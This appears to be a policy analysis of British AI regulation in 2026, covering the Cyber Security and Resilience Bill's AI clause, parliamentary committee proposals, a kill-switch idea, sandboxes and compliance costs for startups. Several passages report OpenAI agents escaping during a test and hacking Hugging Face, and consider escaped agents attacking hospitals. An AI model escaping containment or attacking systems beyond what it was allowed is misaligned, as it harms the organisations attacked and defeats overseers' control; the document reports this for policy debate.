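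The bill also has a gap that better definitions might not close. It covers the security of essential services and their suppliers, but the agents that alarmed politicians in 2026 mostly attacked organisations their developers did not supply. Hugging Face, for example, was not relying on the OpenAI agents that hacked it in July. If an escaped agent attacked a British hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack, but the developer would have broken a British duty only if the regulations covered developers with no contract there. A rule for essential services also does little about fraud or sexualised images.

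### Did Parliament get a proper look?

Smith objects that ministers took a power over companies anywhere in the world with almost no scrutiny. She expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine the clause.

The dates support her. The Commons completed the bill's report stage and third reading on 16 June, as UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records, and the Lords held their committee stage on 1 and 3 September. The Lords committee that examines powers given to ministers had reported on the bill in July, three months before the AI clause existed. Narayan had promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out, but the clause appeared only seven days later. Ministers can answer that they will consult on the secondary legislation,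 and that consultation may well be thorough, but Parliament normally cannot amend secondary legislation and very rarely rejects it.

The complaint about foreign companies is weaker, because data protection law and the Online Safety Act already apply to foreign companies that serve people in Britain. A frontier AI law that exempted them would cover almost no developers.

In August, ministers added a stronger power over foreign suppliers. It would let a senior minister, on national security grounds, order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular technology vendor, or to disable or remove products they had already installed (Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). The minister would not have to name the vendor in public or send it a copy of the order. Britain used similar powers against Huawei's equipment in its 5G networks.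 The new power wasn't written with AI models in mind, but it avoids the problem of jurisdiction because the order goes to the British customer, which can't ignore it. The order also harms the customer, which loses the product.

MPs passed their version of the bill in June, and the Commons debated it again on 24 November. The two Houses had to agree on the Lords' changes before the bill could become an Act. They had not done so by 30 November, when the government promised another amendment after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. At the start of December 2026, the AI clause was close to becoming law, but the regulations that would give it most of its content were still to come.

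### The Business Committee's ten gaps

The Business Committee, made up of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, six days before that debate. When the inquiry opened, Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said in a statement that Parliament "cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". The ten gaps the committee identified fall into four groups.

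| What Britain lacks | Gaps on the committee's list | What it relies on instead |
|---|---|---|
| A standard | Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Each developer's own safety framework |
| Information | Legal power to see models; independent checks on safety claims; compulsory incident reporting; protection for whistleblowers | Agreements with AISI and what developers choose to disclose |
| Duties before release | Controls on training, containment and internal use; evidence of safety; stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Developers' judgement, informed by AISI's tests |
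| Powers and remedies | Power to restrict or halt a model; liability and redress | Persuasion and older laws |

The most important gap in British law is the lack of a standard for how much risk from a frontier model is acceptable, because a regulator's other powers would be hard to use without one. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite rating it "Critical" for cyber risk, neither AISI nor anyone else in Britain could say whether the release was acceptable, because Parliament has never set a limit. The committee thinks the government must make this decision and answer to Parliament for it. A regulator that could halt a model but had no standard to apply would have to invent one under pressure, probably in the week of a release.

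Rules on release miss the danger from models used internally, as the escape of OpenAI's agents during a test showed. Controls on training and containment would address this danger, but they are the hardest for Britain to enforce because most training takes place abroad. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which has staff in London.

Protection for whistleblowers would be much easier. British law already protects workers who report a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. A researcher who thinks that a company has skimped on its tests has a weaker claim to protection when no law requires the tests. New duties on developers would therefore strengthen the position of their British employees, even without a change to employment law, but would do little for staff in San Francisco.

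The committee describes five approaches that may all be needed to fill these gaps: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights with remedies, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. Each has limits when used alone, so the committee wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how old and new laws would fit together.

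The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of the five. It resembles British health and safety law, which since 1974 has required employers to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable and left each employer to work out how. Such a general duty does not go out of date when the technology changes, which is an advantage in AI. But employers can look to decades of court cases and official guidance to see what is reasonable. A frontier developer would have neither, and could spend a lot on lawyers and still not know whether it had done enough. The duty would need detailed guidance from the start, and someone with the expertise to write it.

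### Why AISI should not be the regulator

AISI has that expertise, which is a reason to give it the powers as well. But its work has depended on voluntary cooperation and on its ability to attract talented people, and the committee wants to protect both.

There is a good argument for keeping testing separate from enforcement. Developers let AISI test versions of their models with the safeguards switched off. If AISI could also fine developers, the results could become evidence against them, and they would start bringing lawyers to meetings with AISI. Britain deals with the same problem in aviation by having one body investigate the causes of accidents and another regulate the airlines.

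AISI is also very close to ministers. It sits in the Cabinet Office, and the ministers who negotiate its access to models also want the developers to invest in Britain. A regulator has to be able to rule against a company even when ministers want that company's investment.

But few people can do this work, so a new regulator would either hire them away from AISI or depend on AISI's findings. If it depended on the findings, developers would be as guarded with AISI as if the two were one body. So the separation needs a rule about what AISI may pass on. For example, AISI could warn the regulator of a serious danger, but the regulator would have to gather its own evidence before it could punish anyone. Kyle's plan would have given AISI more independence from ministers, but it left open who would make sure that developers complied.

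### Lord Holmes's bill and the emergency switch

Other parliamentarians have proposed broader and narrower laws. Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, introduced in 2023, covers AI generally. It would create an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor economy-wide risks. It would also give legal force to principles such as safety, transparency and fairness, which regulators currently apply as guidance. Obligations on labelling, auditing and the use of copyright works would be strengthened. Holmes cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, that found 89% of the public supported an independent regulator.

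The bill is better suited to everyday harm than to frontier risk. A benefit claimant wrongly turned down by an algorithm would gain from clearer rules and an authority that noticed when no regulator was responsible. But a duty to be safe and transparent does not specify which tests a frontier developer must run, or require it to give AISI a model to test. Because the bill covers AI broadly, it would also apply to many more startups than a law written for a handful of developers. It is a private member's bill, and those seldom become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time.

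The Joint Committee on Human Rights shares Holmes's concern about everyday harm but would place more of the burden on model developers. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both developers and deployers, and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. This approach may suit application startups better than Holmes's, since the current rules let developers pass much of the legal risk to these startups by contract.

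The emergency switch is the narrowest of the proposals. In June 2026 a group of MPs proposed powers to act when an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). *Alex Sobel's amendment*, the new clause from the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, would have allowed regulations to give ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea in the Lords in September and called it a "vital safety net" (Kelly (2026), *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

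This reserve power would cost developers almost nothing until a minister used it, which makes it the easiest of these ideas to defend to business. Muncaster found support for it from an executive at the security company Okta, who said everyone wants a "big red button". But the power would not reach the servers abroad where most frontier models mainly run. A British minister could order a data centre in Slough to switch off, while an agent attacking a British hospital from Virginia would carry on. Someone with an open-weight model could restart it elsewhere. Shutting a data centre also stops everything else running there, possibly including the hospital's own records system.

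A shutdown power might still help if a runaway system were using British computers, or if criminals had rented them. The minister would need a tested procedure and someone who could quickly say which machines to turn off. The government has begun to plan its response to incidents with AI agents, and the power would make more sense as part of that plan than on its own.

### Waiting for an international agreement

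The government would rather work with other countries first. At Labour's conference in the autumn, Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and then to develop a "new global code". By the end of November the plan had become the Manchester Compact, based on the four guardrails. Reynolds argues that no single country could pass a law on frontier AI.

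This has some merit, because the models and many of the attacks come from abroad. If Britain acts alone, a developer can sell elsewhere, but it could not easily avoid rules that all the large economies shared. An agreement with Washington could also include a promise that the White House will not hold up AISI's access again, which no British Act can secure.

But this is a weak argument for leaving domestic law until later. International agreements do not create duties for companies in British law unless Parliament legislates. Even if the compact succeeded, ministers would still need to decide who inspects developers and what happens to one that refuses inspection, which they have been putting off since 2024.

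The compact may also add little to what developers have already promised. The G20 works by consensus, its members include the United States and China, and it cannot enforce what they agree. In February 2025, Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, even though it was not binding.

Acting through the G20 would also be slow. G20 leaders usually meet towards the end of a presidency, so an agreement might come in late 2027 and a bill to implement it in 2028. The Cyber Bill has taken more than a year and is still not an Act. At that pace, duties on frontier developers would become law in 2029, when Britain must hold a general election. That is a long wait if AISI's leaders are right that clear evidence of an acceleration may come late.

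Parliament needs no one else's agreement to close some of the gaps the Business Committee identified. It could protect whistleblowers who work in Britain, decide who pays when a developer's fault harms a British startup's customers, and make British operators report incidents. None of these measures would require an American company to hand over a model before release, the demand that worries Reynolds. The committee wants domestic measures in the short and medium term, and on the day it published those proposals it also asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention in 2027.

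The best argument for waiting is that an early British law might clash with a later international standard, forcing companies to comply with both. That is a reason to prefer flexible powers to detailed duties. Ministers seem to accept this, since the AI clause in the Cyber Bill leaves the detail to regulations they can change, and they tabled it without waiting for the G20. Burnham will also ask other governments to support prompt incident reporting and independent checks on developers, and they may reasonably ask whether British law requires either.

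## What the government does to help AI startups

The British government offers AI startups computing time, investment, public contracts and looser regulation, and it helps companies build the data centres that startups rent. Ministers could do most of this without the frontier AI bill they kept postponing. How much a firm gains depends largely on whether it trains its own models, because much of the money goes on things that startups building applications on existing models don't need.

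### Computing power, money and sites

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few startups can afford to rent for long. Researchers and some small companies can apply for time on the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers. The most powerful, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in July 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. It is more than large enough for a startup to train a specialist model on proteins or medical scans, but not to train a rival to GPT or Claude. The leading American developers train on clusters of 100,000 chips or more, which they don't have to share with universities. The government plans to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030.

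An application startup gains less from a public supercomputer, which won't cut its bill from OpenAI or Anthropic unless the startup switches to an open-weight model and runs it itself. Even then, the public machines are meant for research, so the startup would need to rent other computers to serve its customers.

The Sovereign AI Unit invests in British AI companies and in the data and equipment they need. Ministers gave it up to £500 million in 2025 and chose James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton, to chair it. One of its first commitments was up to £8 million for OpenBind, a group of scientists producing data on how drugs attach to proteins. That data could be useful to a startup that trains models for drug discovery, but not to the Leeds company that drafts referral letters.

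British AI firms raised over £1 billion in venture funding in the first quarter of 2025, according to the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026). The unit's entire budget is at most half that amount, so it can't add much to the total supply of capital. Its value will therefore depend on whether it backs good companies that private investors have passed over.

AI Growth Zones are sites where ministers speed up planning permission and grid connections for data centres. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, and others followed in north-east England, Wales and Scotland. The companies that build and fill the data centres benefit first. A startup might benefit later, if computing in Britain becomes cheaper or if a customer such as a hospital insists on keeping its data in the country. But a large data centre takes years to build and connect, which is too long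 for a startup with 18 months of funding to wait.

### The state as a customer

In September 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, set a goal of doubling the number of British "unicorns", private companies worth more than £1 billion. He promised to work with Reynolds to identify the next ones and to make the state "an early first customer" (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026). In November 2025 the government had already offered to spend up to £100 million on British AI chips if they met an agreed standard.

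A public contract can be worth more to a startup than a grant of the same size, because it shows other buyers that the product works. Picking future unicorns favours companies that have already raised a lot of money, and most application startups will never be worth £1 billion. The state can also compete with startups. Dom Hallas runs the Startup Coalition, which lobbies for British technology startups. In *The King's Speech*, a briefing for founders, he worried that the government's digital identity scheme would displace the private firms that already check people's identities.

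Ministers can also use procurement to reduce risk without new legislation. A department can require security testing and incident reporting in a contract, and a supplier must accept these terms to win it. However, the terms bind only companies that sell to the state.

### Pressure on regulators to support growth

In January 2025, while Reynolds was business secretary, ministers replaced Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), with Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business. The government wanted the CMA to act more quickly and predictably, and according to the King's Speech notes, it has since moved in that direction.

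A Competition Reform Bill would give the CMA's board a role in the agency's most important merger decisions. An independent panel now leads those decisions, and the law bars board members from taking part. The choice of chair would therefore matter more than it did when Bokkerink lost the job. The bill would also shorten most market reviews, which can take more than three years, to between 18 and 24 months.

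Many startup founders hope to sell to a bigger company, as DeepMind's did to Google, so faster merger decisions suit them. Hallas welcomed the faster investigations. But application startups buy their models and cloud computing from incumbents, so they also need an authority willing to stop those incumbents from buying up competitors or overcharging. A quicker CMA could help with that, but one more reluctant to intervene would not. Because ministers chose a former Amazon executive, people could reasonably suspect that they wanted a more reluctant CMA.

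The Regulating for Growth Bill, which ministers announced in the King's Speech of May 2026, would put pressure on other regulators by strengthening their existing duty to consider economic growth. The stronger duty would apply to a list of regulators that includes the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, and they would have to report on what they had done. Ministers could issue "strategic steers" defining what growth means for each regulator. The government insists that regulators would still put their core duties, such as safety, first.

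Chris Carr, who spent three years developing an earlier and broader bill on regulators, doubts that this will change many decisions. Regulators already have so many duties that one more probably won't make much difference. Carr (2026) reports in *The Regulating For Growth Bill* that officials who tried to count the duties of Natural England, the conservation regulator, gave up at 400. Former heads of the water and energy regulators told Carr they had enough duties that they could always find one to justify what they wanted to do. Judging by the CMA, ministers get faster results by changing who runs a regulator.

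The government also aims to cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25%. In June 2026 the Commons Public Accounts Committee found that the Treasury and the business department had no "robust plan" for cutting the cost of regulation to business (Civil Service World, *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform*, 2026). Kingman and Vadera (2026), in *Taming Leviathan*, point out that the target covers only the cost of proving that a firm has followed a rule, not the cost of following it. For a startup selling to hospitals, a clinical study may well cost more than the paperwork for it.

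### The bill is not a frontier safety law

The official notes on the Regulating for Growth Bill contain no duties on frontier developers, no compulsory testing before release and no new AI regulator. The website Enterprise DNA is therefore misleading when it calls the bill Britain's first concrete "statutory framework for AI oversight" since the 2023 white paper.

The confusion probably comes from the bill's second main power, to create regulatory sandboxes. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a firm may test a product under relaxed or adapted rules. The firm accepts supervision in exchange for having a rule lifted, and a firm that doesn't want a rule lifted can ignore the scheme. The government has AI in mind for these trials, but also medicines, delivery robots and ships without crews.

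If a trial succeeds, ministers could make the change permanent through secondary legislation. Carr calls this potentially "the mother of all Henry VIII powers", which let ministers amend Acts of Parliament without a new Act. Carr supports the idea because Parliament has so little time for new Acts that electric scooters are still illegal on public roads years after the transport department proposed legalising them. As with the AI clause in the Cyber Bill, the difficulty is that Parliament could only accept or reject what ministers concluded from their own trial.

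Rachel Reeves, Healey's predecessor, had promised the sandbox legislation for autumn 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK Launches Advisory AI Growth Lab With Legal Services Pilot*. In September Healey said the powers would be ready to use in 2027.

### The AI Growth Lab, running and proposed

The AI Growth Lab is the government's sandbox for AI products that fall under several regulators. The name covers both an advisory scheme, which is now running and changes no rules, and a proposed scheme that would relax rules and needs the bill. The table draws on *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the original proposal from the science department (DSIT), and on the official pages for the advisory scheme.

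| | Advisory Lab (running) | Statutory Lab (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Any organisation in the sector with a British legal entity or branch | Startups, large companies, global AI developers and public bodies, with criteria for each sandbox |
| What changes | Regulators explain how existing rules apply | Ministers suspend or alter named rules for participants |
| What stays the same | Every legal requirement | Proposed "red lines": consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property |
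| How long it lasts | Up to nine months | A limited period, not yet fixed |
| Who is liable for harm | Whoever would be liable outside the Lab | The same, because claims under consumer law, contract and tort are unaffected |

The advisory Lab began with legal services. Participants get joint advice from the Legal Services Board, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the regulator for conveyancers and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Applications closed on 27 September 2026, and the first group was to have around 10 to 12 participants, according to MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026). Participants receive no money. They also don't get a "safe harbour" (a promise that regulators won't act against them), according to the UK government's *AI Growth Lab* page for applicants.

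A joint meeting with both regulators is a modest but useful service. A firm that wants to put client files through Claude has to satisfy rules on confidentiality and data protection, and asking both regulators at once is cheaper than paying a lawyer to predict their views. But the service reaches only a dozen firms, a very small share of the market, so most startups will benefit only if the regulators publish their decisions.

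Many legal startups are also subject to few professional rules that the government could relax. Rose (2026) reported in *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* that in December 2026 the government praised four companies for using AI to improve access to justice, three of them unregulated. Anyone in England and Wales may give legal advice, and only certain work, such as conducting a court case for a client, is reserved for authorised lawyers. Customers of an unregulated firm can sue it but generally can't complain to the Legal Ombudsman. In this part of the market, gaps in the rules may harm consumers more than the existing rules hold back startups.

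DSIT expected companies in the statutory Lab to attract 6.6 times as much investment as they would without it, and suggested that sandboxes can bring products to market 40% faster. It took both figures from a 2023 OECD paper. The investment figure very likely overstates the effect, because regulators choose promising firms for sandboxes and many of those firms would have attracted investors anyway. The 40% figure comes from the Financial Conduct Authority's scheme for financial firms, and trials in hospitals may take much longer.

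### An X-ray model in the statutory Lab

DSIT uses radiology as its example of how a rule can hold AI back. British law requires a registered health professional to take responsibility for interpreting each scan, so a model can flag a possible tumour or draft a report, but it can't issue the report alone.

There is a strong case for trying. Over the past year, nearly 750,000 imaging cases in the health service waited more than four weeks for a report, according to the King's Speech notes. Demand for scans is growing by about 7% a year, and the number of radiologists by about 3.9%. If both rates continue for five years, each radiologist will have roughly 16% more scans to read.

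A startup in Manchester might have a model that can pick out clearly normal chest X-rays, so that no radiologist needs to look at them. The UK government's guide for businesses, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), sets out the stages the startup would go through.

1. **Finding the barrier.** The startup, or a regulator, shows that the rule on registered professionals prevents the trial.
2. **Legislation.** Ministers create a sandbox for this kind of product and suspend that rule for participants. The startup can't apply until they have done so.
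3. **Application and terms.** The startup applies and agrees the limits of the trial. Its licence might cover adults at two hospitals for a year, exclude patients with suspected cancer, and require radiologists to check a sample of the scans afterwards.
4. **Testing.** The model issues reports on real patients while the Lab monitors it. The Lab can stop the trial at any time.
5. **Evaluation.** Officials study the results, and ministers decide whether to propose a permanent change in the law.
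6. **Wider use.** If the law changes, the startup can sell the product to any hospital, and so can its competitors.

The fifth stage is hard because rare mistakes take many scans to detect. Suppose radiologists recheck 3,000 of the model's reports and find no serious mistakes. The evaluators could then be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. But at a rate just under that, a service that used the model to read a million X-rays a year could still make close to 1,000 serious mistakes. To rule out rarer mistakes, radiologists would need to recheck many more scans, which would use up the time the model was supposed to save. Radiologists also miss things, so the trial should measure their mistakes too and compare the model's with theirs.

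If the model misses a tumour, the patient can still sue the hospital or the startup, but may find it harder to win. A negligence claim requires proof that someone failed to take reasonable care, and a hospital that had followed its licence exactly would have a good defence. English law is also unsettled on whether software counts as a "product" under the rules that make producers liable without proof of negligence. Keeping the right to sue therefore protects patients less than it seems to. The government could solve this by requiring participants to carry insurance that pays injured patients without a finding of fault.

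The example also shows a problem with the red lines. DSIT proposed that no sandbox should relax safety provisions, yet the rule it wants to test in radiology exists to protect patients. If Parliament applied the red line to all safety rules, this trial would be illegal. If it allowed exceptions for rules that a product might make unnecessary, ministers would have wide discretion over which rules qualified. The July guide promises "maintaining standards and protections" but doesn't resolve this question, which the bill will need to settle.

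The advisory Lab would give the same startup a clearer explanation of why it couldn't run the trial. The startup could get more practical help from the AI Airlock, a sandbox the medicines regulator already runs for AI medical devices. One participant is TORTUS, whose software listens to a consultation and writes notes for the clinician to check. The Airlock is looking at how often a developer can update such a model without an excessive approval process each time. The scheme now has funding for several years, according to the UK government's *Regulation action plan progress report* (2026).

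### How much regulation holds startups back

Ministers use surveys to support the case for sandboxes. According to the King's Speech notes, nearly a third of British AI startup leaders are considering moving abroad because of "regulatory complexity and capital constraints". That figure combines two complaints with very different remedies, and leaders who consider moving may not move. DSIT cites a call for evidence in which 60% of businesses called regulation a barrier to adopting AI. Businesses that object to regulation are more likely to answer such a call, so the share among all businesses could be much lower.

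Finding customers may be the larger problem for startups. Only 21% of British businesses were using AI in autumn 2025, according to the official figure that DSIT quotes. In its response to the proposal, *What the AI Growth Lab gets right*, the Royal Statistical Society agreed that the Lab would make AI easier to develop and adopt, but named skills gaps and poorly prepared data as bigger barriers. Relaxing a rule won't lead an accountancy firm to buy a startup's product if the firm's records are spread over 40 spreadsheets.

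Capital and computing power matter most to startups that develop AI models, because these companies have to spend heavily before they have anything to sell. The supercomputers and the Sovereign AI Unit are more useful to them than any sandbox. Nearly all AI startups have trouble hiring, since those in London compete for researchers with Google DeepMind and the British offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Public computing time might persuade a few researchers to start a company, but they would still need money for salaries.

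A sandbox can make a decisive difference to a startup that cannot legally sell its product without one, like the X-ray model. A startup that is short of customers or money mainly gains a credential to show investors. A sandbox does little to reduce the cost of complying with rules that a startup can already meet, because it changes only a few rules for a few firms.

### Where growth and safety pull apart

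Most of this help has little effect on frontier risk. Sandboxes lift existing rules, but Britain imposes no duties on frontier developers that a sandbox could lift. A few thousand public chips won't produce a model that can break into a well-defended network. Sandboxes do create more everyday risks, such as a missed tumour or bad legal advice, often for people who didn't agree to the trial. Responsible AI UK, a research programme, objected that the sandbox proposal gave no meaningful role to users and affected communities, even though the trials might relax their safeguards. Trials could include a patient representative with the power to ask for a pause at very little cost.

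Agents are the exception, because an agent that handles client money or files court documents in a live market could do damage well beyond the trial, as the escapes of 2026 showed. DSIT suggested a sandbox for agents in professional services, which global AI developers could apply to join. It thought a Lab run from the centre of government could draw on AISI's knowledge of advanced AI. For agents, the licence should require this, and AISI or another independent tester should examine the containment before the trial begins.

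The growth duty could later interfere with safety decisions. It doesn't apply to AISI's tests, because AISI isn't a regulator. But if Parliament created a regulator for frontier models and ministers added it to the list of regulators under the duty, they could give it guidance on growth while it was deciding whether to halt a release. Parliament could avoid this by exempting the new regulator from the duty.

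The Sovereign AI Unit creates a different conflict of interest. When the state owns part of a model startup, it loses money if a safety rule delays the startup's product. The sums are small for now. The unit could also use its position to require the companies it backs to let AISI test their models.

Some measures would both help startups and reduce risk. Legal academics at the British and Irish Law, Education and Technology Association (BILETA, 2026) want the Lab to legally protect researchers who attack high-risk models to find their weaknesses. British testing firms would gain work they can't do now without legal risk, and developers would learn of more faults before criminals found them.

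## Do safety rules burden startups more than large firms?

Ministers who want startups to grow have an obvious reason to avoid a frontier AI law if startups would bear much of its cost. Google already employs compliance lawyers, whereas a startup with 12 staff might have to take an engineer off its product. The argument against such a law has four premises:

1. Much of the cost of obeying a safety rule is fixed, so it doesn't grow with the size of the firm.
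2. A fixed cost takes a bigger share of a small firm's revenue.
3. The rules in question would reach startups.
4. The lost competition would do more harm than the rules would prevent.

Compliance has large fixed costs, which burden small firms more than large ones. It is much less clear that duties on frontier developers would apply to many startups. Nobody has good figures for comparing the competition lost to safety rules with the harm those rules prevent.

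### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

If a rule costs a firm with yearly revenue R a total of F + vR a year, the burden as a share of revenue is F/R + v. Here F is the fixed compliance cost and v is the extra cost for each pound of revenue.

Suppose complying with safety rules has a fixed cost of £2 million, enough for a small safety team, some outside testing and legal advice. That is 20% of revenue for a firm that earns £10 million and 0.02% for one that earns £10 billion. Adding variable costs of 1% of revenue brings the totals to 21% and 1.02%. These figures are illustrative, but any fixed cost that is the same for both firms takes a thousand times larger share of the smaller firm's revenue.

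A young startup may have no revenue, so its savings are a better measure of what it can afford. If it has £5 million in the bank and plans to spend it over 18 months, a £2 million bill uses up about seven months of funding.

Small firms may also pay more for the same work. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) examined California's official estimate for a privacy risk assessment, which was 120 hours of staff time at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. A firm with no staff to do the work would have to hire a consultant. At the $148 an hour that Rinehart found for cybersecurity consultants, the same assessment would cost $17,760.

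Fines can also fall harder on small firms. The maximum fine under the Cyber Bill is never below £17 million, which is 170% of turnover for a firm with a turnover of £10 million, while a firm with a turnover of £10 billion faces at most 4%. A regulator would be very unlikely to fine a small firm that much, but the firm's investors will still consider the risk. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by applying the lower of its two limits to small firms.

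In practice the gap between firms would be smaller than a thousandfold, because large developers would have more compliance work. They release more models, put them into more products and have more incidents to investigate. A startup with one model and 200 customers wouldn't need a £2 million safety team under a well-written law.

### What frontier duties might cost

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports often-quoted estimates that bringing some systems and models into line with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000, or up to 17% of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 paper, written three years before the EU passed the Act and before it added duties for general-purpose models. The estimate covers uses that the EU considers high-risk, such as software for choosing job applicants, so it is a better guide to what a broad British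 AI Act might cost an application startup than to what a frontier testing duty would cost OpenAI.

A closer comparison is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. Companies with very large models or computing clusters would have had to report to the department every quarter and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. Officials expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies. With 15 companies, that averages about 333 hours each, or about $33,500 at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers.

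Industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. One executive estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company, but she runs a firm that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so it isn't clear how she would know. Rinehart also asked three chatbots, which gave estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. He concludes that officials tend to underestimate the hours needed, but for this rule one chatbot's estimate was lower than the official figure and another's was close to it. In 2018, the US Congress's audit office reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found both large overestimates and large underestimates.

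Reporting is the cheapest of the duties under discussion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes much more extensive checks, in which outsiders with access to confidential information would assess a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards and verify its claims about safety. If an audit took ten specialists three months, it would cost about $720,000 at the consultant's rate of $148 an hour. This rough guess suggests that a full set of frontier duties could plausibly cost on the order of £2 million a year.

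| Duty | Cost per firm | Share of 10 million in revenue | Share of 10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, some systems and models | Up to €400,000 | 4% | 0.004% |
| American frontier reporting, official hours at a lawyer's rate | About $33,500 a year | 0.3% | 0.0003% |
| American frontier reporting, the executive's figure | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | 5.7% to 8.2% | 0.006% to 0.008% |
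| Independent audit, illustrative | About $720,000 | 7.2% | 0.007% |

The cost of testing depends heavily on who builds the tests. The Zero Energy cyber range took months to build, but a dozen runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost only about $2,000. If AISI builds a test once and runs it on everyone's models, taxpayers bear most of the cost of building it and small developers pay very little. If the law instead requires each developer to build its own tests, each one has to pay that cost itself.

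Ministers could still make developers pay for regulation. The Cyber Bill will let regulators recover the full cost of their work on network security, according to ADS's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*. If a future regulator of frontier AI had the same power, a flat fee would again burden small firms more than large ones, while a fee based on turnover would avoid this.

Britain has no official estimate of the burden its own AI clause would place on firms. The Cyber Bill's impact assessment, in the UK Parliament papers, is dated 12 November 2025, eleven months before ministers tabled the clause.

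### Would the rules reach startups?

Most startups that use AI license somebody else's foundation model or adapt an open one, according to Engine's *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness*. Engine lobbies for American startups, but the pattern is very likely the same in Britain, where startups have less money to spend on training. According to UKTN, the bill that Peter Kyle planned in 2024 would have covered "ChatGPT-style models", and no British startup trains one at the frontier.

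For a startup that did reach the frontier, £2 million would add only about 2% to the cost of a single training run. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Training on that scale takes about 70 million hours of chip time at 400 trillion useful operations a second, which comes to roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips lower that cost, but a company that can raise such a sum can also pay for a safety team.

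So the third premise is mostly false for a narrow law, but it becomes true if the law defines "developer" too broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes both companies that train models from scratch and those that "significantly extend" an existing frontier model, by training it further or adding major features such as tool use. This is a sensible way to catch dangerous modifications, but it arguably also covers a startup that connects Claude to a law firm's files and lets it send emails, because that adds tool use. If Parliament copied this definition without exempting small firms, the law could apply to much of the British AI industry.

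In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose to avoid burdening startups by writing the rules for large AI developers, regardless of which models they train or how people use those models.

The Cyber Bill could bring startups under regulation in a different way. It extends regulation to critical suppliers, data centres and companies that manage other firms' computer systems, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. A startup whose model helps a water company decide when to open its valves could be a critical supplier. Covering it would be reasonable, because even a small supplier can cause a serious flood. Startups can't rule out being covered until ministers write the regulations.

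### What happened after the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is probably the best-studied case of a technology rule that may have favoured large firms. It took effect on 25 May 2018 across the EU, which then included Britain. It restricts what organisations may do with personal data, gives people rights over their data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue.

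Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and similar services. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using software that made the visits appear to come from France. On each visit, they recorded which suppliers' systems the site contacted.

One week after the law took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep large suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms. By the end of the year, both figures had returned to their earlier levels overall. In advertising, which regulators had criticised most, sites still used 6% fewer suppliers and the market was 6.3% more concentrated.

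The researchers counted which suppliers the websites chose, so this result does not prove the fixed-cost argument, although it is often read that way. They suggest that websites may have preferred large suppliers because those suppliers offered a better product or lower legal risk. A small supplier that had paid every compliance cost could still have lost business because potential customers had never heard of it.

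The recovery is also hard to interpret. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and many sites were contacting suppliers before visitors had consented. The burden on small suppliers may have faded because firms learned to comply, or because they realised that nobody was checking. The study gives more weight to the first week than to the later figures, because the use of suppliers had been growing for years and there was no clean group of unaffected sites for comparison.

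The evidence on new products is more worrying. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

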